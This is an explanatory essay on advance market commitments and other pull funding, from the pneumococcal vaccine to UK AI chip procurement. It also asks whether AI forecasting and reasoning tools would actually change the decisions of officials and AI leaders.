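Economists distinguish push funding, which pays for work, from pull funding, which pays for results. A research grant is push funding, since the team keeps the money even if its tool fails. A prize is pull funding. So is an advance market commitment, a binding promise, made before a product exists, to buy it if it meets a stated standard. An anchor customer is an early buyer large enough to make a new product worth developing. It may sign an advance commitment or just be known to need a lot of the product.

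Pull funding helps when developers know more than the funder about their chances. A weak team loses nothing by applying for a grant, but it is less likely to spend its own money in the hope of a payment on delivery. A binding promise also protects developers from what economists call the hold-up problem, which Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022) analyse in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*. Once a company has paid for research and a factory, a buyer can bargain the price down, and a company that expects this invests too little. But somebody has to pay for the work until the product is ready, and a small nonprofit often can't.

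### The pneumococcal vaccine

The best-studied commitment was for a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2007 the World Health Organization estimated that the bacterium killed more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion that year, and the vaccine alliance Gavi launched the scheme in 2009. Kremer, Levin and Snyder, who had helped to design the scheme, review how it went in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020).

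Manufacturers signed ten-year contracts to sell the vaccine for at most $3.50 a dose. In return, each received a share of the $1.5 billion in proportion to the supply it promised. Gavi expected to need 200 million doses a year, so a company that promised 30 million could claim 15% of the fund, or $225 million, as a top-up on its first sales. That averaged 75 cents a dose over the whole contract. Tying each share to promised supply was important because a simple bonus on every dose would have let a single manufacturer build a small factory and slowly collect the whole fund.

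In 2010, GSK and Pfizer each promised to supply 30 million doses a year, and they raised their commitments as Gavi asked for more. By 2016 the vaccine had reached 60 of the 73 eligible countries, at more than 160 million doses a year. By 2018 almost half the children in those countries were getting the full course. Kremer and his co-authors estimate that the vaccine had saved about 700,000 lives by early 2020.

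It is unclear how many of those lives the commitment saved. A vaccine for the strains common in rich countries already existed, and versions for poor countries were in late trials when the donors made their pledge, so the commitment can't be credited with the invention. Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that they have no valid counterfactual, and that nobody knows when the vaccines would have come without the commitment or at what price.

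The paper's best evidence is a comparison between the pneumococcal vaccine, which had an advance commitment, and the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without one. Coverage in Gavi countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine. If its coverage had grown at the slower rotavirus rate, 67 million fewer infants would have received it. But the two vaccines may have differed in many other ways. An outside review, *Unjournal Evals*, suggested further checks on how robust the paper's estimates are.

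Activists also objected to the price, arguing that $3.50 was more than a dose cost to make. The economists reply that the relevant figure is the lowest price at which the companies would have taken part, which nobody knew. If donors could have bought a year of healthy life for $1,000 elsewhere, a price of $2 would have been a mistake at anything above a 2.5% risk of the companies refusing, because losing the vaccine would have done much more harm than overpaying for it. They concede that at least one company would probably have accepted less than $3.50, since both stayed when the price fell to $2.90.

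### Carbon removal and integrated circuits

Frontier, a group of corporate buyers, borrowed the idea in 2022 for technologies that take carbon dioxide out of the air and store it. These were much further from the market than the vaccine had been. Most of Frontier's money goes into offtakes, which are contracts that pay when the supplier delivers. A smaller part goes into prepurchases, which pay early and so work more like grants.

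By October 2026, according to Frontier's *Progress*, the group had signed contracts worth $679 million for about 1.84 million tonnes, an average of $370 a tonne. Suppliers had delivered 91,837 tonnes, or 5%, more than two-thirds of it in the previous eleven months. Latitude Media's *Frontier just backed a startup pitching CDR plus energy to data centers* put deliveries across the whole industry at about 2.5% of tonnes sold. Many of the plants are still under construction, so low deliveries don't mean the plan has failed, but after four years its main results are new companies and contracts.

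Frontier may well have caused some of that. According to Frontier's *Annual update 2024*, its members were the first customers of 26 of the 33 companies with prepurchases, and the supplier's first offtake buyers in 9 of 11 offtakes. Being first is a sensible measure, though another buyer might have come along a few months later.

In June 2026 Frontier added $915 million, bringing its total commitment to $1.8 billion. Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026) lists Anthropic among the buyers, so at least one leading AI lab already takes part in such a scheme. Frontier will now make only 10 to 15 large bets, with contracts of eight to ten years. It also wants each project to show how public policy could pay for the removal once the contract ends, since suppliers will still need buyers then.

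The American government was that kind of buyer for integrated circuits, the chips that put many electronic components on one piece of silicon. By the figures historians usually cite, it bought every integrated circuit sold in the United States in 1962, mainly for the Apollo spacecraft's computer and the Minuteman missile. By 1968 businesses were buying them too, so the government's share had fallen to just over a third, and the average price had dropped from about $50 to less than $3. Commercial computer makers were slower to adopt the chips, and IBM's System/360, announced in 1964, still used an older kind of circuit.

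Companies would surely have adopted the chips eventually, but early military sales gave manufacturers several years of practice at making them. The government paid $50 because it needed small, light electronics, whether or not an industry followed. A buyer's own need is a sounder basis for a market than charity, so a ministry that urgently wants fewer mistakes in its briefings would be a better anchor customer for an AI tool than a foundation that wants ministries to adopt it.

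### A worked example

Suppose a tool that helps officials check briefings would cost $12 million to develop. It could sell 50,000 seats (licences for one user each), and each would bring in $60 after running costs. That comes to $3 million, so nobody builds it. A funder now promises to top up each sale. The top-up that lets the developer break even is

s = C / (pN) − m,

where C is the development cost, p the chance of success, N the number of seats and m the developer's own margin on each.

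| Situation | Chance of success | Seats sold | Top-up per seat | Expected income | Expected profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 100% | 50,000 | $0 | $3 million | −$9 million |
| Success is certain | 100% | 50,000 | $200 | $13 million | +$1 million |
| The tool might fail | 80% | 50,000 | $200 | $10.4 million | −$1.6 million |
| Larger top-up | 80% | 50,000 | $240 | $12 million | $0 |
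| A general assistant takes half the users | 80% | 25,000 | $240 | $6 million | −$6 million |

At $240 a seat, the funder pays $12 million if the tool succeeds and nothing if it fails, or $9.6 million on average. A grant that covered the same expected loss would also cost $9.6 million, so pull funding isn't cheaper in this example. It moves the risk from the funder to the developer, and investors usually want a higher return for taking on risk. The funder gains only if the promise attracts better teams than a call for grant applications would, or if its own staff are poor at judging which projects will succeed.

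The last row is the most worrying for AI. When a laboratory adds a similar function to its chatbot, the developer needs $540 a seat to break even. The funder could partly protect the developer by paying a lump sum once the tool meets the standard. If the lump sum is $6 million and the funder also pays $120 a seat, the developer still breaks even at 50,000 users, and losing half of them costs the developer $3.6 million instead of $6 million. But the funder might then pay $6 million for a tool that hardly anyone uses.

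### Writing the contract

"Better judgment" is much harder to specify in a contract than the strains a vaccine has to cover. The funder could pay for a measured result, such as officials with the tool finding at least 20 percentage points more of the errors planted in a set of sealed briefings than officials without it. But developers would then have a reason to build a tool that is good at finding planted errors, which may differ from the errors officials really make.

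A very detailed specification can be worse than a loose one, as the US Air Force's grant competitions showed. Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement* gives the example of a conventional, tightly specified call to "Develop Capability to Measure the Health of High Impedance Resistive Materials". In 2018 the Air Force began running open competitions, where firms suggest their own ideas. According to an opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2021), it awarded more than 2,200 open contracts in about two years, to firms that were on average almost ten years younger and half the size of other applicants.

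Those firms might have done well anyway, so Howell and colleagues compared winners with firms that narrowly lost the same competition, as Howell had done for energy grants. Winning an open award led to more defence contracts outside the grant programme, more venture capital and more patents. Winning a conventional award had no such benefit and tended to keep firms dependent on the programme. The open format helped even after the researchers accounted for the different kinds of firms it attracted.

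This is the best evidence here on how public buyers should word a request, though the awards paid for research and didn't promise to buy the product. It suggests that contracts should specify the result and leave the design open. Officials should also have to pay part of the price. In the vaccine scheme, countries contributed 20 cents a dose. Kremer and his co-authors consider such payments a useful test for products still far from the market, because buyers won't pay for something they don't want, even if it meets the specification. The test can still fail if a ministry is willing to pay for a tool that saves time but doesn't improve its decisions.

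Somebody has to decide whether the tool passed. If the funder decides, it can find faults after the developer has spent its own money, which brings back the hold-up problem. If the developer picks and pays the judge, the judge has a reason to be lenient. The contract could name an independent panel before work begins and require that the panel's fee and the top-up money be held in an account neither side controls. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* proposes something similar on a larger scale, with frontier companies paying into a common fund for assessors. Qualified judges are scarce, though, because few people understand both AI and government decisions, and many of them work for the laboratories or depend on the same few donors.

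A separate account also makes the promise more credible. Much of the new philanthropic money is in AI shares, and a developer would be unwise to spend $12 million relying on a pledge that could lose half its value before delivery.

AI products also change faster than contracts. A standard written for the models of 2026 might be trivial for any chatbot to meet in 2028, and the funder would then have to pay for a tool that adds nothing. The funder could instead require the tool to beat the best general assistant on sale on the day of the test, and repeat the test every six months. But the developer can't know how good that assistant will be. If that uncertainty cuts its chance of success from 80% to 40%, the top-up it needs to take on the risk rises from $240 to $540.

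The funder may also pay for something that was coming anyway. If there is a 60% chance that someone would have built the tool by the same date without help, $12 million buys only a 40% chance of making a difference, or $30 million for each additional tool. The vaccine's backers could accept those odds because the vaccine was so valuable. An AI funder could hold an auction in which developers bid for the smallest top-up they would accept. A company about to launch the product anyway can afford to bid close to zero, so the funder wouldn't pay it much. The auction works only with enough bidders. GSK and Pfizer both charged the maximum price in 2010, when they were the only suppliers.

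### The British government as first customer

The largest advance market commitment in AI so far appears to be for chips. In November 2025 the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, promised £100 million to buy AI hardware from domestic start-ups once their chips met a set performance standard. She admitted this was small by American or Chinese standards and didn't explain how the payments would work, according to UDN's *英投資1.3億美元挺AI產業*.

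The UK Government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), published in June, raised the sum to £150 million. The money is for new chips specialised in inference, which means running a trained model. The chips will go into a £750 million public supercomputer, and the government plans to spend another £250 million on other specialised hardware for it. Ministers no longer guarantee that the chips will be British. They say only that British firms are well placed to compete, according to Raconteur's *UK AI funding*.

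The government planned to award the £150 million in the summer of 2026, but no winner seems to have been made public by early December. *Expression of interest AIRR heterogeneous supercomputer host site selection*, a notice from the science and technology department (DSIT), gives early 2028 as the date the chips are expected to be in use, so it is too early to tell whether the promise has produced a chip.

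The commitment may not have been needed. Fractile, a British company that makes inference chips, raised £165 million in May 2026. In November it raised more than £500 million, over three times the value of the whole commitment, at a valuation of more than £5 billion, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). Another candidate, OLIX, had raised a nine-figure sum in July. Private money was plainly available for these chips, so they are an odd choice for a tool meant for neglected products. Still, the government's promise may have encouraged some of these investors, and a working installation would help either company win other customers.

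If either company bids, the state will also be in the awkward position of assessing a supplier that it partly owns. The government's Sovereign AI fund has bought shares in both, and the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* confirms the investment in OLIX.

A second British scheme is closer to ordinary public procurement. It began with £100 million, according to the UK Government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*, and has grown to £180 million. Departments set a problem, and small companies develop a solution, test it in real conditions and keep the intellectual property. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* announced the first two winners on 2 December 2026. Arondite gets £3.1 million for software that lets the armed forces switch between suppliers' AI models, and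 Doubleword gets £2 million to make models cheaper to run on British computers. LBC's *British AI firms handed first contracts in £180m government scheme* reports that Doubleword hopes to halve the cost of each unit of AI output. The two contracts use less than 3% of the money. The next round opens on 7 December.

None of these purchases favours augmentation tools over autonomous agents. Cheaper inference helps both, and it may help agents more, since an agent that works for hours runs its model far more than an official who asks a few questions. The second scheme could suit augmentation better, because a department can set a problem such as missed errors in briefings, but so far none of the winners is working on a problem of that kind.

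### Commitments for safety and reasoning tools

Few people have even proposed purchase commitments for AI safety or better reasoning. One post argues for large prizes for specific achievements, such as making it harder to steal a model's weights, and cites the pneumococcal vaccine as a precedent. PulseAugur's *AI safety advocates propose prize money to spur innovation*, an AI-written summary, gives no sums or rules. Public money for AI safety still mostly funds work upfront rather than paying for results. The Alignment Project, which the UK Government set up for research on keeping AI systems under control, offers grants of up to £1 million and computing credits worth up to £5 million.

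The sum a funder has to promise depends on the product, and it can be much smaller than the famous commitments, whose size may put small funders off. Suppose a checking tool built on an existing model costs $500,000 to develop, has an 80% chance of success and could sell 1,000 seats across twenty ministries at the same $60 margin. The developer would break even on average with a top-up of $565 a seat, so the funder would have to set aside $565,000. Several donors could share that, as Frontier's buyers do.

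Recruiting the ministries would be harder than finding the money, because twenty of them would have to agree on one test, let outsiders see old briefings and pay their share of the price. A funder could start by asking them to sign a conditional order, agreeing to pay only if the tool passes the test. If hardly any signed, the funder would learn, before spending much, that the tool lacked users as well as investors.

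## Whether better tools for key decision-makers would change their decisions

A funder might hope to have a large effect by giving better tools to a few powerful people, some of whom, such as regulators and the heads of AI laboratories, also decide how AI develops. This plan depends on those people using the tools, forming more accurate beliefs as a result, and making different decisions that lead to better outcomes. A ministry can buy a good tool and leave it unused, or use it and decide exactly as before.

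### How the chances multiply

Suppose a funder pays for a forecasting assistant. For one decision, the funder guesses how likely each middle link is to hold if the links before it have held.

| Link | Guess | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The tool reaches the decision-maker | 30% | 30% |
| The decision-maker uses it | 50% | 15% |
| It makes their beliefs more accurate | 30% | 4.5% |
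| The decision changes | 20% | 0.9% |

If a $2 million assistant has a 0.9% chance of changing a decision, the change must be worth about $222 million for the assistant to break even on average. A better choice about a flood barrier that costs billions could be worth that much, and avoiding a war certainly would be, but few officials ever face such choices.

The expected cost per changed decision is much lower if the official keeps using the tool, because they have to receive it and be persuaded to use it only once. Suppose the official makes 50 decisions, each with a 6% chance of changing if they use the tool. Allowing for the chance that they never use it, the funder can expect 0.45 changed decisions, at about $4.4 million each. There is still an 86% chance that no decision changes.

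Nobody has measured these four chances. Their product is 0.06% if each is half the guess, and 4.6%, about 80 times as much, if each is 1.5 times the guess. Some decisions will also change for the worse. If a quarter of the changes each do as much harm as one of the others does good, the tool is worth half as much as it would be if every change were good. A funder who multiplies an invented chance by the value of preventing a world war can justify almost any grant, so it helps to check the links against evidence.

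### Mayors who changed a policy

The best evidence that information can change what leaders do comes from Brazil, where mayors have a lot of power over local policy. For *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) worked with a national association of municipalities. Mayors of 1,818 towns in the study attended the association's convention. The researchers invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes, and 37.9% of those invited came. The researchers asked local officials 15 to 24 months later whether their town was sending such letters. Among towns whose mayors had not been invited, 32% were. Attending the session raised the chance by 10 percentage points.

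Most of the invited mayors did not attend, so an invitation raised the chance of adoption by only about 4 percentage points. That is more than four times the 0.9% in the example, but reminder letters are much cheaper and simpler than a flood barrier. The mayors also knew the association that invited them, and the researchers can't rule out that a recommendation without evidence would have worked as well.

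In a separate experiment, 764 officials, most of them mayors, held tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States and could trade them for the findings of a study of early childhood programmes. On average, they gave up tickets worth roughly $36. Most participants changed their beliefs after learning the findings, though about a quarter did not. Officials seem to want this kind of information when somebody brings it to them, but the experiment doesn't explain why they don't look for it themselves.

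### How officials read uncertain evidence

Having seen the evidence, an official can still draw the wrong conclusion from it. The standard rule for combining an old belief with a new study is

new estimate = old estimate + k × (study's result − old estimate),

where k = V(old) / [V(old) + V(study)] and V is the variance, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose an official expects a flood-warning scheme to cut damage by 10%, and a study finds 20%. If the study is as uncertain as the official, k is one half and the estimate should rise to 15%. If the study's variance is three times as large, k is one quarter and the estimate should rise only to 12.5%.

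In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) used workshops run by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank to test whether people follow this rule. Their respondents included government officials, aid agency staff and researchers. Each respondent assigned probabilities to a programme's possible effects, saw new results, and then assigned probabilities again. The experimenters randomly varied the results and their margins of error.

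People paid too little attention to the margins of error and changed their views more in response to good news than bad. Together, these biases could lead them to expect an effect almost 10% larger than the rule implies, with a range of uncertainty 31% too narrow. The officials also started out more confident than the researchers, although they knew less about the programmes. The mayors in the Brazilian experiment did not clearly favour good news, so that bias may depend on the setting.

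A tool could therefore give an official accurate evidence and still leave them overconfident. Vivalt and Coville found that showing a study's sample size instead of the equivalent margin of error partly remedied this. The flood-barrier tool might show that one estimate uses 12 years of records and the other 60, rather than print two ranges that the official will skim past.

### Trials that cities ran and then ignored

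Some American cities had evidence from their own residents but made little use of it. Between 2015 and 2019, a group that applies behavioural science to public services helped 30 cities run 73 trials of small changes to letters and emails, such as a simpler notice about unpaid traffic fines. When DellaVigna, Kim and Linos later contacted every department involved, they found that the cities had adopted a tested version in only 27% of cases (*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, 2023).

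How well a version worked made little difference to whether cities adopted it. They adopted 30% of the versions with a clear benefit and 25% of those with no benefit or a negative effect. DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues (2024), in a policy brief with the same title, report that 118 experts had predicted 47% and 11%. Staff who said they remembered a result were right in 14 of 15 cases, so forgetfulness doesn't explain the small difference.

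Adoption depended on whether the city had already been sending the letter. Cities adopted the new version 67% of the time when a trial changed an existing letter, but 12% of the time when it introduced a new one. An existing letter has staff and a routine behind it, so changing the words takes little effort, whereas somebody has to organise a new letter every time. The cities didn't choose at random which letters were new, so other differences could also matter, but the gap was just as large between trials in the same city.

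The researchers estimate that the cities got only a third of the improvement they would have seen if they had adopted everything that worked. When asked what would help, city employees ranked higher priority from their leaders near the top and stronger evidence near the bottom.

This gives builders of augmentation tools a reason to start from the documents officials already produce. A ministry with a standard submission form could add a box showing which flood estimate the recommendation depends on, and the tool could fill it in. Officials would be much less likely to keep opening a separate website, even if its forecasts were very good.

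### The forecasts that intelligence analysts left alone

The closest precedent for giving governments better forecasts is an internal prediction market that the US intelligence agencies opened in 2010. Staff traded points on whether events would happen, and the prices showed the crowd's estimate of each event's probability. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that about 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts before the funding ran out in 2020. One insider estimated that finished intelligence reports cited the market only 10 to 20 times in that period.

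The forecasts were probably good, though researchers dispute how good. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, took 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports, posted the same questions on the market and found the market more accurate. But the reports expressed likelihoods in words, which other analysts had to convert to percentages, and the conversion may have caused some of the error. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, argues that the study doesn't establish that the market was more accurate.

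Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals about why the forecasting programme failed. Sixty percent described bureaucratic obstacles, such as having no office responsible for putting the forecasts into reports. Some analysts may also have feared a public record of their mistakes. Fifty-six percent said decision-makers weren't interested, and 48% said people didn't know how accurate the forecasts were. Only 8% blamed difficulty of use, and 8% a lack of transparency. These are the opinions of people who knew the programme, many through earlier work on forecasting, so they don't prove why it failed.

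Many interviewees thought a senior champion could fix much of this. If an under-secretary asked to see the crowd's forecast in every report, analysts would have a reason to include it. Sixty percent also favoured requiring analysts to mention the forecasts and explain any disagreement, though some warned that this would become a box-ticking exercise.

Money and official backing did not ensure that forecasting tools were used. An article that Horowitz co-wrote for Lawfare counts a dozen American government forecasting programmes between 2008 and 2018. One of them funded the Good Judgment Project, which identified superforecasters, people who predict world events unusually well. The project's training material reached intelligence analysts, but none of the interviewees knew of an attempt to include its forecasts in a finished report.

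### What AI forecasters can do in 2026

AI has since made forecasts much faster and cheaper. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes asking a system from the company FutureSearch whether American respiratory infections would halve by 2040. The system split the research among several AI agents, read websites, and after five minutes gave a 7% chance and explained its reasoning. A team of superforecasters would have taken weeks and cost thousands of dollars.

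The systems have also become more accurate very quickly. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters outscored bots in all four quarterly comparisons from mid-2024 to mid-2025, although one of the gaps was small enough to be due to chance. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) said the professionals were still ahead and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that by September, AI systems had taken first, second and fifth place in Metaculus's seasonal tournament.

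The Forecasting Research Institute made a bigger claim in July in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which uses the institute's own benchmark. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. The company has an obvious commercial interest, but its objection is sound.

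Some of the benchmark's questions also come from prediction markets, and forecasters see the market's price before they answer. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The copier line* that neither the superforecasters as a group nor any of the 527 forecasters tested by August had reliably beaten that price. A system can therefore score well on those questions by copying the market, but a ministry's question about one river mouth has no market price to copy.

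Officials also need conditional forecasts, such as how much flood damage to expect with and without a barrier, and these are harder to make. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions about a year ago, it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. The experts Scott Alexander spoke to think AI is still behind the best human forecasters on these questions, and they expect gradual improvement.

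Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose ministers would approve the barrier only if new studies showed a higher risk of flooding. A forecaster could then rightly predict more flooding if the barrier goes ahead, because approval would be a sign that the risk was higher. A careless reader might conclude that the barrier causes floods. Ministers need a causal forecast, which compares the same river with and without the barrier. Nobody can check such a forecast directly, because only one of the two will happen.

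### From forecasts to tools for officials

Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes tools that builders might make with these abilities. One is a forecasting service that turns a vague question into several precise ones, forecasts each and explains where the answers may miss what the user meant. This would address a complaint from the intelligence interviews that the market's forecasts were interesting but not relevant to people's decisions. Another is a scenario planner that simulates a policy hundreds of times, with AI playing each important actor, and reports which events made the most difference. The planner is much harder to test than the forecasting service, because a scenario for 2030 can't be checked until then. Forethought also proposes automated briefings that collect the facts a person needs for each coming decision.

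There is very little public evidence of governments using such tools. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that the British forecasting company Mantic has worked for the British government, but gives no details of the work or its effects. A founder of Preseen, another forecasting company, says hedge funds are the quickest to buy.

*Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), written by a forecaster who works with Preseen, suggests that using forecasts may now be harder than producing them. The intelligence market's history supports this. Few interviewees had complained about cost or delay, which AI removes, and AI can't give an analyst's manager a reason to care about the forecasts. Forethought expects the same difficulty and advises builders to find someone inside an organisation who would stake their own reputation on the tool.

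### A fellowship for builders

The Future of Life Foundation acted on this theory with its *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*, planned for July to October 2025. It offered researchers and builders $25,000 to $50,000 each for 12 weeks, plus advice and a shared office near San Francisco. Fellows would plan and prototype tools that help people understand complex situations and act together, then present their work to possible funders. The foundation feared that disoriented leaders might misjudge the dangers of AI or fail to cooperate, and thought such tools "could be decisive in averting existential risk".

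There seems to be no public evidence connecting any of the fellows' projects to a decision by a government or laboratory. That isn't surprising after 12 weeks of work, because a prototype has to become a finished product before a ministry can try it. The estimate therefore has to include the chance that this happens. If one prototype in ten becomes a working tool, the 0.9% chance of changing a single decision falls to 0.09%, or one changed decision for every $56 million in stipends of $50,000. If each finished tool helped with 50 decisions, the figure would be about $1.1 million, plus the much larger cost of finishing the tools. The result therefore depends almost entirely on whether people keep using the tools, and the foundation could learn a lot by counting the prototypes that still have regular users.

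### When leaders already know

Leaders often know which choice is better but have reasons not to make it. A minister may put off building a flood barrier because the government would have to pay for it before the election, and a flood probably won't happen by then. Anthropic cited competition as one of its reasons for dropping its promise to pause, and no forecast would have removed that competition.

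But incentives and ignorance often both affect a decision. Anthropic also cited unclear test results, and better tools might help with those. In Brazil, mayors who couldn't run again adopted the reminder letters about as readily as those who could, so the prospect of re-election doesn't seem to have determined who adopted them, at least for a cheap policy.

Information can also change decision-makers' incentives. If the opposition, the press and the people living by the river can see a minister's flood forecast, ignoring it becomes politically riskier. This works only if they trust the forecast and the minister can't keep it secret. A funder with one tool to offer would probably do better to look for an official who already wants an accurate answer than to try to overcome a leader's interest in an inaccurate one.

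### Equipping rivals

Any planning tool that helps a careful government will help an aggressive one too. Preseen's founder told reporters he was a little scared that Russia or China might have better systems. Forethought accepts that its proposed tools could help people scheme at others' expense. It guesses that the tools would do more good than harm, but calls this a judgment worth revisiting.

The effect probably depends on the kind of decision. Two governments that both expect to win a war can't both be right, and accurate forecasts might persuade at least one of them to negotiate. But forecasts of when an opponent will be weakest favour the attacker. A funder can support the first use by choosing tools for early warning, negotiation or checking agreements, though it can't control what others build from the same methods.

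### Relying on the tool and its maker

An official who consults a forecasting tool every day may stop practising the judgment needed to notice when it is wrong. If all ministries use the same tool, they will also make the same mistake at the same time. The officials in Vivalt and Coville's experiment were already too sure of their conclusions, and a precise-looking percentage could make that worse.

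Ministries could ask officials to write down their own forecasts before they see the tool's. Comparing both with what later happens would show whether officials still add anything to the tool's forecasts and whether their judgment is getting worse. It would also give each official the kind of personal track record that some intelligence analysts may have feared, so ministries might have to keep these records out of performance reviews.

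The maker of a tool gains influence even if every forecast is honest, because it decides how to interpret a question, which sources to trust and what to put first. A company that also sells flood defences could favour higher flood estimates without stating anything false. Outside audits, published records of past accuracy and a second tool from an unconnected maker would reduce this influence, though the second tool would help less if both ran on the same laboratory's model.

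### Power for the few who have it

The theory of change appeals to small funders because it needs only a few users, but giving those few better foresight than everyone else could make them harder to challenge. Forethought warns that if more computing power keeps improving forecasts, those who can afford the best forecasts could outmanoeuvre or manipulate the rest. It thinks the tools are most likely to be beneficial if many people have them.

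Forecasts that give traders a private advantage can already be very profitable. According to Hindustan Times, one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Profits like that depend on knowing something other traders don't, so they shrink as more people buy the same tool. A flood warning, by contrast, is just as useful to a ministry when everybody has it. Funders can therefore favour forecasts that remain useful after publication, and make publication a condition of the grant.

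When a government forecast has to stay secret, a funder could offer the same tool to the people who check the government's work, such as auditors, courts and parliamentary committees. Serving them would cost more than equipping one minister's office, and the minister might be less keen to take part. But a committee that could test the flood estimates itself would be harder to mislead, and it could present the tool's findings to a minister who had never used it.
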